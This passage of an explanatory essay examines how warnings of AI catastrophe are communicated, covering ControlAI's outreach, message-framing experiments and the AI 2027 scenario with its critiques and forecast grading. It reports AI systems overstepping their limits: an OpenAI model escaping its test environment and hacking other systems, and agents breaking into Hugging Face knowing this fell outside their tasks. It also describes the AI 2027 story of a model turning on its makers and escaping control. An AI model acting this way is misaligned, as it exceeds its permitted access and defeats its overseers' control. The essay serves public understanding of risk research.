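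The accounts do not show which explanations changed minds. García Martínez judged this from conversations with people who had agreed to meet, and at first sought out parliamentarians already interested in AI. Nobody measured their beliefs before and after, or compared them with similar members whom ControlAI had not briefed. García Martínez acknowledges that politicians are usually too polite to criticise a visitor, and so treats a signature as better evidence than praise. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment posted on an online forum, estimates that about 48.5% signed after a meeting. That is higher than the early figure of one in three, but it does not show how many would have signed without a meeting.

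Parliamentarians were also hearing about AI from other sources. García Martínez mentions the growth in sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, and ControlAI's subscribers in Britain sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers and journalists. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warning of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Some members may have found this warning more persuasive than any meeting, because an intelligence chief has no campaign to promote.

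ControlAI wants a ban on developing superintelligence, but the statement asks only for regulation, so a member who signs it does not necessarily support a ban. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords leading the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, but also serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

Eleven of the supporting MPs, from three parties, also sponsored an amendment that would create legal powers to deal with catastrophic AI risk, though the House of Commons had not considered it when the forum assessment appeared. ControlAI has also taken its briefings abroad. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States.

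## Experiments on how messages about AI catastrophe are framed

ControlAI's adviser judged which explanations worked by watching people who had agreed to a meeting. Researchers can learn more by randomly assigning people to see different messages and comparing the groups, and several have done this with warnings about AI catastrophe. They vary the framing, meaning which aspect of an issue a message stresses, while keeping the facts the same. For example, a message about AI can stress extinction or lost jobs, or describe the same danger in a frightening or hopeful way. The results seem to conflict. Headlines about doomsday made people take the danger more seriously in one study, but extinction came last of six themes in another.

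### The distraction argument

The largest of these studies tested a complaint about extinction warnings. In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, quotes a *Washington Post* article from the following week that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk".

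The critics argue that attention, money and legislators' time are limited, so devoting them to a speculative catastrophe leaves less for people AI is harming now. The present harms they usually mention are biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) add the power of the largest technology companies and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many of the claims bold but unsubstantiated. They also describe a Californian bill, vetoed by the governor, that was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from AI models more advanced than any yet built. Critics thought such bills distracted American lawmakers from present problems.

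Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. On this account, AI executives talk about a future danger that makes present ones look small and that only they seem qualified to manage. The evidence is mostly about timing. A 2021 European Commission document on AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. Kayser-Bril says that a few months later she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly agreed on this strategy and thinks they probably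 just noticed that the message worked.

The fact that investment in AI and fear of it rose together doesn't show that one caused the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that the release of ChatGPT increased both. The paper disputes, premise by premise, the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from current harms. It accepts that such talk could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms. The 2023 statement is abstract and concerns the future, but it doesn't argue against dealing with present harms.

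### Doomsday headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between the groups.

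Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

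| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 came very close, and if they had stopped after two studies, critics could have cited it as evidence of distraction. But it did not recur in the larger third study. The published figures for that study imply a standard error of about 0.15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly

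0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ −0.2 to 0.4.

The headlines are therefore unlikely to have lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points out of ten.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps the ten-point scale, like the British risk register's score for deaths, didn't go high enough to separate them.

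Ratings are also a lenient test of whether the warnings distract people, because participants can rate every concern highly. The early studies included rankings and a petition for responsible AI development, where concerns compete more directly, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. They state without qualification in their title that the warnings "do not distract". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

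Critics can accept these results and keep most of their argument, because evidence about individual readers doesn't show whether talk of extinction changes political agendas, research funding or the attention of regulators. A regulator may worry equally about deepfakes and extinction but have enough staff to work on only one of them. To test whether warnings shift priorities in this way, researchers would have to follow budgets, hearings and draft laws for several years and separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT. So far there are only anecdotes, and they conflict. Von der Leyen's speech supports the critics, but the British government's analysis of chronic risks counts against them because it covers several present harms from AI and leaves out loss of control.

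### Extinction against jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand regulation of AI, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they looked for the messages most likely to achieve this. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

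They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Participants saw four messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each participant did this 15 times and so saw each message about

15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times.

Because participants have to choose, they cannot call every message persuasive, as they can when rating messages one by one.

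Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Participants more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk scoring lowest. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

Three messages are a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average score was zero, because participants picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Different extinction messages might also have scored better. AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction are one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the weapons result may mean that participants found catastrophe more compelling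 when the message named a familiar means. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, suspect that worries about world security raised the weapons score.

The method compares messages only with one another. Suppose that 20 people in every 1,000 would sign a petition without seeing any message, 30 would sign after a message about extinction and 50 after one about jobs. The extinction message would then increase signatures by half and still rank below the jobs message. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so they cannot tell this situation from one in which talk of extinction puts people off. They also did not measure what people did. Their focus groups give a reason for caution about jobs, the top-ranked theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

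Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction scored low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Psychologists have evidence for each tendency in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experimental evidence that any of them explains reactions to AI.

They advise campaigning first on jobs and children. They hope the resulting laws, such as compulsory safety tests and independent audits, would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, though they admit that politicians might stop at parental controls for chatbots. This reverses the distraction argument, since people worried about extinction would be drawing attention to present harms.

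Campaigners can do this honestly if they believe what they say about jobs and children and are open about their larger worry. The advice from Trippenbach and colleagues on vivid stories is harder to defend. They argue that stories of real harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, help to make AI a political issue "regardless of how common they may be". They base this on the availability heuristic, and a campaign that relies on it will mobilise people partly by making such cases seem more common than they are. The campaign may also lose credibility if supporters who joined to protect children learn that the organisers were mainly worried about something else. The message test could not measure either effect.

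Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to record their reactions as they listened. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for safety rules appealed to all of them. The argument began with current problems, including jobs, privacy and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped from its isolated test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how much the order mattered, but this order would at least let a speaker be open about extinction without starting there.

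### Fear, hope and something to do

Psychologists have studied when frightening health messages work. According to protection motivation theory, people who hear of a threat judge how serious and likely it is and whether they can deal with it. In 1992 Kim Witte built on this with the extended parallel process model, which predicts three reactions. People who see little threat ignore the message. People who feel threatened and able to act protect themselves. People who feel threatened but helpless try to control their fear instead of the danger by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

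*From Emotion to Expression* (2026) summarises a 2000 meta-analysis by Witte and Mike Allen. Strong fear appeals with a clear solution changed attitudes and behaviour more than weak or unclear ones, but too much fear without a way to cope could have the opposite effect. A larger 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues casts doubt on the last point, because it found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Across 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total, the average effect was d = 0.29. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message scored higher than the average person in the comparison group. Fear appeals worked better when they described an effective response.

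Most of this evidence comes from subjects such as smoking, where listeners already accept that the danger exists and can do something about it themselves. Warnings about AI catastrophe often lack both advantages. Witte's model predicts that people who regard the danger as science fiction will ignore the message, even if it proposes a good solution. People who do believe in the danger cannot remove it alone, as a smoker can by quitting. They have to hope that regulation would work and that enough other people would support it. The parliamentarians who asked ControlAI what they could do were asking for the part of the message that was missing, a way to act on the threat.

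*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that Johanna Roniger ran with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly divided them into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. One dealt only with the danger, one emphasised promising work to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

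The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the frightening article rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". Participants found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect. The frightening article produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more willing to read or talk about the risks.

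Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support, and the hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not show that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation", although that claim appears in an automatic summary on the online forum where Roniger posted the results.

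The study only modestly supports the theory of fear appeals. As the theory predicts, people who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to favour it, but people who already favoured regulation may have been more inclined to think it effective. The theory also predicts an advantage for the mixed article, which contained both a threat and a response, but that article did not clearly outperform the others on any outcome. Roniger says the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. In replies to readers, Roniger adds that the articles differed in more than emotional tone and that the results are too limited for solid recommendations.

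### An evening lecture and a packet of articles

People who hear a longer argument may react differently from people who read a few headlines. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

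Attendees' mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because attendees chose between broad ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved from one range to the next. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 chose the same range.

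Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to generalize about experts. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares think this reflects greater clarity. But specialists still disagree widely after years of study, so newcomers who feel surer after an hour may be overconfident.

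The audience had chosen to attend an event with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and 93% of those who answered both surveys already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. There was no comparison group, and attendees who had just heard the speaker may have felt some pressure to agree, although their answers were anonymous. The survey shows that such an event can move part of a sympathetic audience, but sceptics who would never have come might react differently.

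In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid 97 Americans who had not sought out the subject to take part. Between January and May 2026, participants answered questions about AI, read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on its catastrophic risks and social harms, and then answered questions again.

After reading the packet, people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit a real change and no change. The evidence for a change was very strong in both cases, with a factor of about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's beliefs about humans losing control of AI, one of the main dangers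 that such warnings describe. However, the questions about control were different before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change.

In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, some of which used human-like language. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The difference had little or no effect on readers' opinions. Avoiding words like "think" may therefore make a warning more accurate, but it probably won't make it much more believable, at least in one sitting.

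Wilson, an advocate of more public communication about AI risk, ran a simpler pilot study. After reading a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52% of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, because people are poor judges of how much an article has changed their minds and may want to please the person who gave it to them.

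### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies measured different outcomes against different comparisons.

| Study | What the researchers compared the message with | Outcome | Result for the catastrophe message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | No headlines | Belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe | Increased |
| Roniger | Control group | Assessment of existential risk | Increased, most after the frightening article |
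| Roniger | Control group | Support for regulation | Increased after all three articles |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages on five other themes | Which message people find most compelling | Extinction came last |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | The same people beforehand | Estimated probability of catastrophe | Mean rose by 6 percentage points |
| Hou and colleagues | The same people beforehand | Opinion of AI's effect on society | Worsened |

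Hoes and Gilardi's result is consistent with the message test. A headline about extinction can make people take extinction more seriously, and they may still prefer to sign a petition about jobs. A person may also think a catastrophe is probable but oppose regulation because they think it would not help, or think it improbable and support regulation for other reasons.

Experiments on other subjects confirm that how close a problem feels and how much people support policies to address it can change by different amounts. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories with an AI system about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. This made cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites feel closer than an expert's story did, by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But policy support rose by 0.16 standard deviations for science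 funding and 0.54 for satellite security.

Campaigners can say with reasonable confidence that a short warning about AI catastrophe makes many people more concerned, at least for a few minutes. Americans in an online survey also found messages about jobs and children more compelling. The experiments do not establish that extinction messages fail to persuade anyone, that hopeful articles win more support for regulation than frightening ones, or that either kind leads people to act. Hoes and Gilardi's work makes it hard to argue that doomsday headlines cause individual readers to forget about present harms, but it does not settle the argument about funding and political agendas.

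Even the better-supported claims have limits. The researchers questioned people immediately after the message, so we don't know how much of the effect lasted until the next day or until an election. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, as did Hou and colleagues. Most participants in all these studies were American. Outside an experiment, people can skip the article, and those who read it are likely to see a rebuttal soon afterwards.

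Several of the researchers also want the public to be more worried about AI. Soares was the speaker at Harvard and also co-authored the survey, and Roniger had a grant from Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. Trippenbach and colleagues set out to find messages that mobilise people, although their result probably disappointed many people who campaign on extinction. Advocates can run sound experiments, but they are likely to ask how far a message moves people towards their own view, and to count a larger shift as a success.

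By that standard, the best message would be one that convinced everyone that extinction was 90% likely, whatever the true risk. The studies did not test whether people came away better informed. Hou and colleagues quizzed participants on what they had read, but only to exclude those who had not paid attention. Researchers cannot check anyone's estimate of extinction risk against the truth, but they could test whether readers know the rough range of specialists' estimates, can describe how a catastrophe might happen and can name a serious objection. A dull article might do better than a frightening one on these measures.

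## AI 2027: a warning written as a story with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), an online story published in April 2025 about the next few years of AI development, describes how a catastrophe would happen and when, details that most extinction warnings leave out. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Eli Lifland had the best all-time record in RAND's forecasting competition. They wrote the content with Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style.

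### From personal assistants to two endings

"AI 2027" follows an invented company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. In mid-2025 AI companies sell assistants that can order a burrito but often bungle the job. By early 2026 OpenBrain's AI writes enough code to speed up the company's research on algorithms by 50%. In mid-2026 China begins merging its AI companies' research. By the end of the year, junior programmers are struggling to find work and 10,000 people have protested in Washington. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that a new model might be able to hack into other servers and copy itself there if it escaped.

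During 2027 the AI takes over the research and surpasses humans at every task. Staff then find signs that the newest system is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending the committee keeps using it, and in 2030 the AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending the committee restricts the system and builds others that people can monitor. Humanity survives, but a few people hold enormous power.

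AI 2027 draws on trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its writers worked on one period at a time, asking what would come next, and after reaching an ending they scrapped the draft and started again. They published the forecasts behind the story separately. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in August 2021. It got many things wrong but correctly anticipated broad controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

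The story reached people in power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo testified at a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" in September 2026, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declined to attend.

It is hard to tell whether a story changes a leader's mind. In 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". Some people credit the film with helping bring about the arms treaty he signed in 1987, but he had worried about nuclear war since at least his 1980 campaign, so the film may only have strengthened a view he already held.

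### What critics said about the model, the numbers and the style

The most detailed criticism concerned the forecast of when AI would match the best human programmers. One version of the forecast extrapolated the "time horizon", the length of the longest task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were doubling every few months. The forecast gave considerable weight to the possibility that the doublings would speed up, each taking 10% less time than the one before.

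In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out where this leads. If the first doubling takes five months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

On this assumption, an AI could handle tasks of unlimited length within about four years, whether it started with tasks of one second or one hour. The result therefore depended much more on the assumed speed-up, which was largely a judgement, than on the starting point, which researchers had measured.

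The authors defended the speed-up, partly by arguing that an AI able to do year-long projects would need few new skills for two-year ones. They conceded that a graph they had shared on social media did not represent what their model typically produced, and they withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth. Corrections to the model contributed to a change in Lifland's forecast that July.

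Other readers objected to the precision. The website shows figures such as OpenBrain's yearly revenue ($35 billion in 2026) in a panel that updates as the reader scrolls, which makes guesses look like measurements. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when each is unlikely, because people can examine them. The authors also wrote that their forecasts were much less reliable after 2026, and that the progress they described in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster, but readers had to open a box in the text to find this.

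The resemblance to fiction was partly deliberate, since Alexander had volunteered to make the text engaging. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, called it a work of fiction. Sympathetic interviewers also made comparisons with films. Douthat (2025) opened *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* by asking when Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, would be "fully operational". Kokotajlo made such a comparison himself at the Senate hearing, where he complained that OpenAI had let METR examine only one of several incidents involving its AI agents. He likened this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

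AI 2027 answers the charge of fiction by stating that its aim is "predictive accuracy". It invites people to write rival scenarios and offers thousands of dollars in prizes. This is a reasonable answer because, unlike a thriller's, its dates are meant to be checked against events.

AI 2027 is open to a mild suspicion of self-interest. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, the team included Jonas Vollmer of Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic. Kokotajlo, however, acted against his own financial interest when he left OpenAI, because he risked losing his shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company.

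### The dates moved later, then earlier

In the story, AI overtakes humans in 2027, but neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland thought this was more likely than not. The table gives the year by which each saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
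| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Most of these figures come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo leads. For April 2026, the table subtracts a year and a half because the forecasters said their medians had moved that much earlier. The non-profit's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to faster-than-expected progress in AI coding.

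The press noticed when the forecasters first moved their dates back. In January 2026 the *Guardian* ran a story that the *Irish Examiner* carried as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had misstated the size of the change. Some implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Some mistook the output of a new online model for Kokotajlo's opinion, though the model used Lifland's settings by default. Several compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median.

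An invented forecast shows why the last mistake matters. Suppose someone gives AGI these chances of arriving:

| 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13% | 12% | 11% | 9% | 40% |

The forecast's mode, the single most likely year, is 2027, but its median is 2030 because the chances up to then add up to 51%. A journalist who compared the two would report a three-year delay even though the forecaster had not changed any numbers. Kokotajlo's median did move by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

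AI 2027 is partly to blame for readers taking 2027 as its prediction. Its title used the mode, the single most likely year, and a footnote gave the authors' medians. The authors added a clarification to the website only in November 2025, seven months after publication.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project again moved its dates slightly earlier. It also announced that its future forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without governments slowing it down. Earlier publications had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had not allowed for them. This ambiguity is serious in a warning, because readers need to know whether the date already assumes that someone acts on the warning.

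### The story compared with events

Because the story contains dates and figures, AI Futures Project could check its own predictions. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70% to 90% of that pace.

| The story | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
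| Leading company earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year in late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| OpenBrain is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead among top American companies was 0–2 months |
| AI begins to automate coding in early 2026 | The authors judged this "very on-point" |
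| China merges its AI research in mid-2026 | There was no sign of this by August |
| China's best models are about six months behind | The gap was about seven months |

AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, and the result depends on the method. The 65% came from averaging categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but nearly half of those were about computing power, so the authors preferred the lower figure. The choice of comparison mattered more for the disputed graph. AI's coding time horizon was advancing at 66% of the expected speed when measured against the published curve, but was slightly ahead of a typical run of the authors' model. The scenario's least accurate prediction was about how much the public would care about AI. AI Futures Project wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, which is a tempting explanation for anyone grading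 their own forecasts.

A real break-in by AI agents came earlier than the story might have led readers to expect. In the story, OpenBrain's staff discover in January 2027 that a model might be able to break into outside servers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said that about a thousand agents took part and knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The parallel is not exact, since OpenBrain's staff were worried that their model could copy itself and survive on its own.

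*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much too little, and AI experts somewhat too little. Only company leaders had mostly expected too much, and only slightly. *AI 2027* modestly overestimated the speed of progress in a period when most people underestimated it. This record supports its account of how quickly AI was improving, but provides little evidence about whether the AI would turn on its makers, because the story's dates for that have not yet arrived.

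### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, although the second event is only one way the first could happen and so cannot be more probable. The invasion provided a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

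*AI 2027* invites the same mistake. Suppose an extinction story has five steps: companies automate AI research, progress then speeds up greatly, the resulting system has goals that its makers did not intend, nobody stops it in time, and it becomes able to kill everyone. Give each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%.

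A reader who agrees with every step may finish the story convinced, although it has only a one-in-three chance of happening. Adding a detail with a 20% chance, such as the AI using biological weapons in 2030, lowers the probability of the whole story to about 7%.

It would be equally wrong to conclude that the risk of extinction is 7%. The system might use another method or act in another year, or people might misuse AI that has no goals of its own. If four other stories each had a 7% chance, and at most one of the five could come true, the total risk would be 35%. Showing that one plot is far-fetched therefore does not show that extinction is far-fetched.

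Multiplying probabilities can also make a risk look too small. The calculation above works only if each 80% assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If someone instead estimates each step separately, the chance of all five could be as high as 80%, because the same conditions might bring about every step. Fast progress, for example, makes it harder to notice bad goals and to stop the system in time.

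### Experiments with stories

Researchers have tested parts of this, though not with *AI 2027* itself. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, reports that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Viewing habits weren't randomly assigned, so people who already distrusted machines may simply have watched more of these films. Still, although such films can make a warning sound silly to some people, they may have prepared others to take it seriously.

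Tabi Ward and colleagues tested short stories on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. The stories were about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. For each topic, one version followed a single victim and another gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern about AI, but those about an individual raised it more. The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, but this explanation is less certain than the main result because they did not vary vividness independently of the other differences between the stories.

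The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only one set in the future. The others resembled news reports. An invented victim can evidently move readers at least as much as a kind of case that really happens, which should worry anyone who wants concern to follow evidence. The technique also suits extinction poorly, because a story about one victim leaves out the scale, which is the main reason to care about extinction.

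In the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, some participants worked with an AI system on an even more personal kind of scenario, a story about themselves. They filled in a form about their lives, and the system used it to write an opening, such as one in which funding cuts put a specialist's appointment 14 months away. They then spent about six minutes continuing the story while the system suggested phrases. The system mostly added concrete detail, and the participants added feelings. Compared with people who used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, they felt closer to the issue, by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for attacks on satellites. Their support for policies on satellite security was also 0.67 standard deviations higher, but for science funding the difference was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance.

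Co-writing a story had the most influence on people who knew little about science funding, raising their support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading an expert's story. Better-informed participants hardly changed. Most people are unfamiliar with the idea of an AI catastrophe, so personal scenarios might work well for it, but nobody in the study wrote about one. The method also doesn't depend on the scenario being likely, as one of the researchers' demonstrations of the software is a world in which gravity stops working.

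### A revised date and a revised probability

Most newspapers treated the changing impact odds for asteroid 2024 YR4 as a normal part of science, but some treated it as a retreat when Kokotajlo moved his median forecast by two and a half years. Part of the difference is in how each forecast reached the public. The astronomers published a probability. *AI 2027* was also based on a range of probabilities, but most readers remembered one year.

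A median date also tends to move later even when the forecaster learns nothing surprising. In the invented forecast above, suppose 2027 ends without AGI. The remaining chances add up to 85%, half of which is 42.5%. The running total from 2028 passes 42.5% in 2031, so the median moves from 2030 to 2031. A headline could call this a delay, even though the forecaster has only ruled out 2027.

Even with better headlines, AI forecasts would still differ from asteroid forecasts. An asteroid's path is already fixed, whereas the date of AGI depends on future investment, laws and discoveries, and perhaps on how people respond to the forecast. When asked whether another year of data would reduce their uncertainty, a forecaster at AI Futures Project said that it should on average, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". AI forecasters also agree less than the three asteroid centres did. Kokotajlo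 and Lifland used the same model, but their January 2026 forecasts still differed by four years.

An outsider can still check whether a forecaster is learning or making excuses. A forecaster who is learning keeps old forecasts public, says in advance which evidence would matter, keeps the question fixed, and sometimes revises a forecast in a direction that is inconvenient for their argument. Kokotajlo and Lifland do fairly well on this test. Before the results came in, they listed the figures they would watch in 2026, and they have moved their dates both earlier and later. They do less well at keeping the question fixed, because they changed their model several times and clarified only in August 2026 what their dates assumed.

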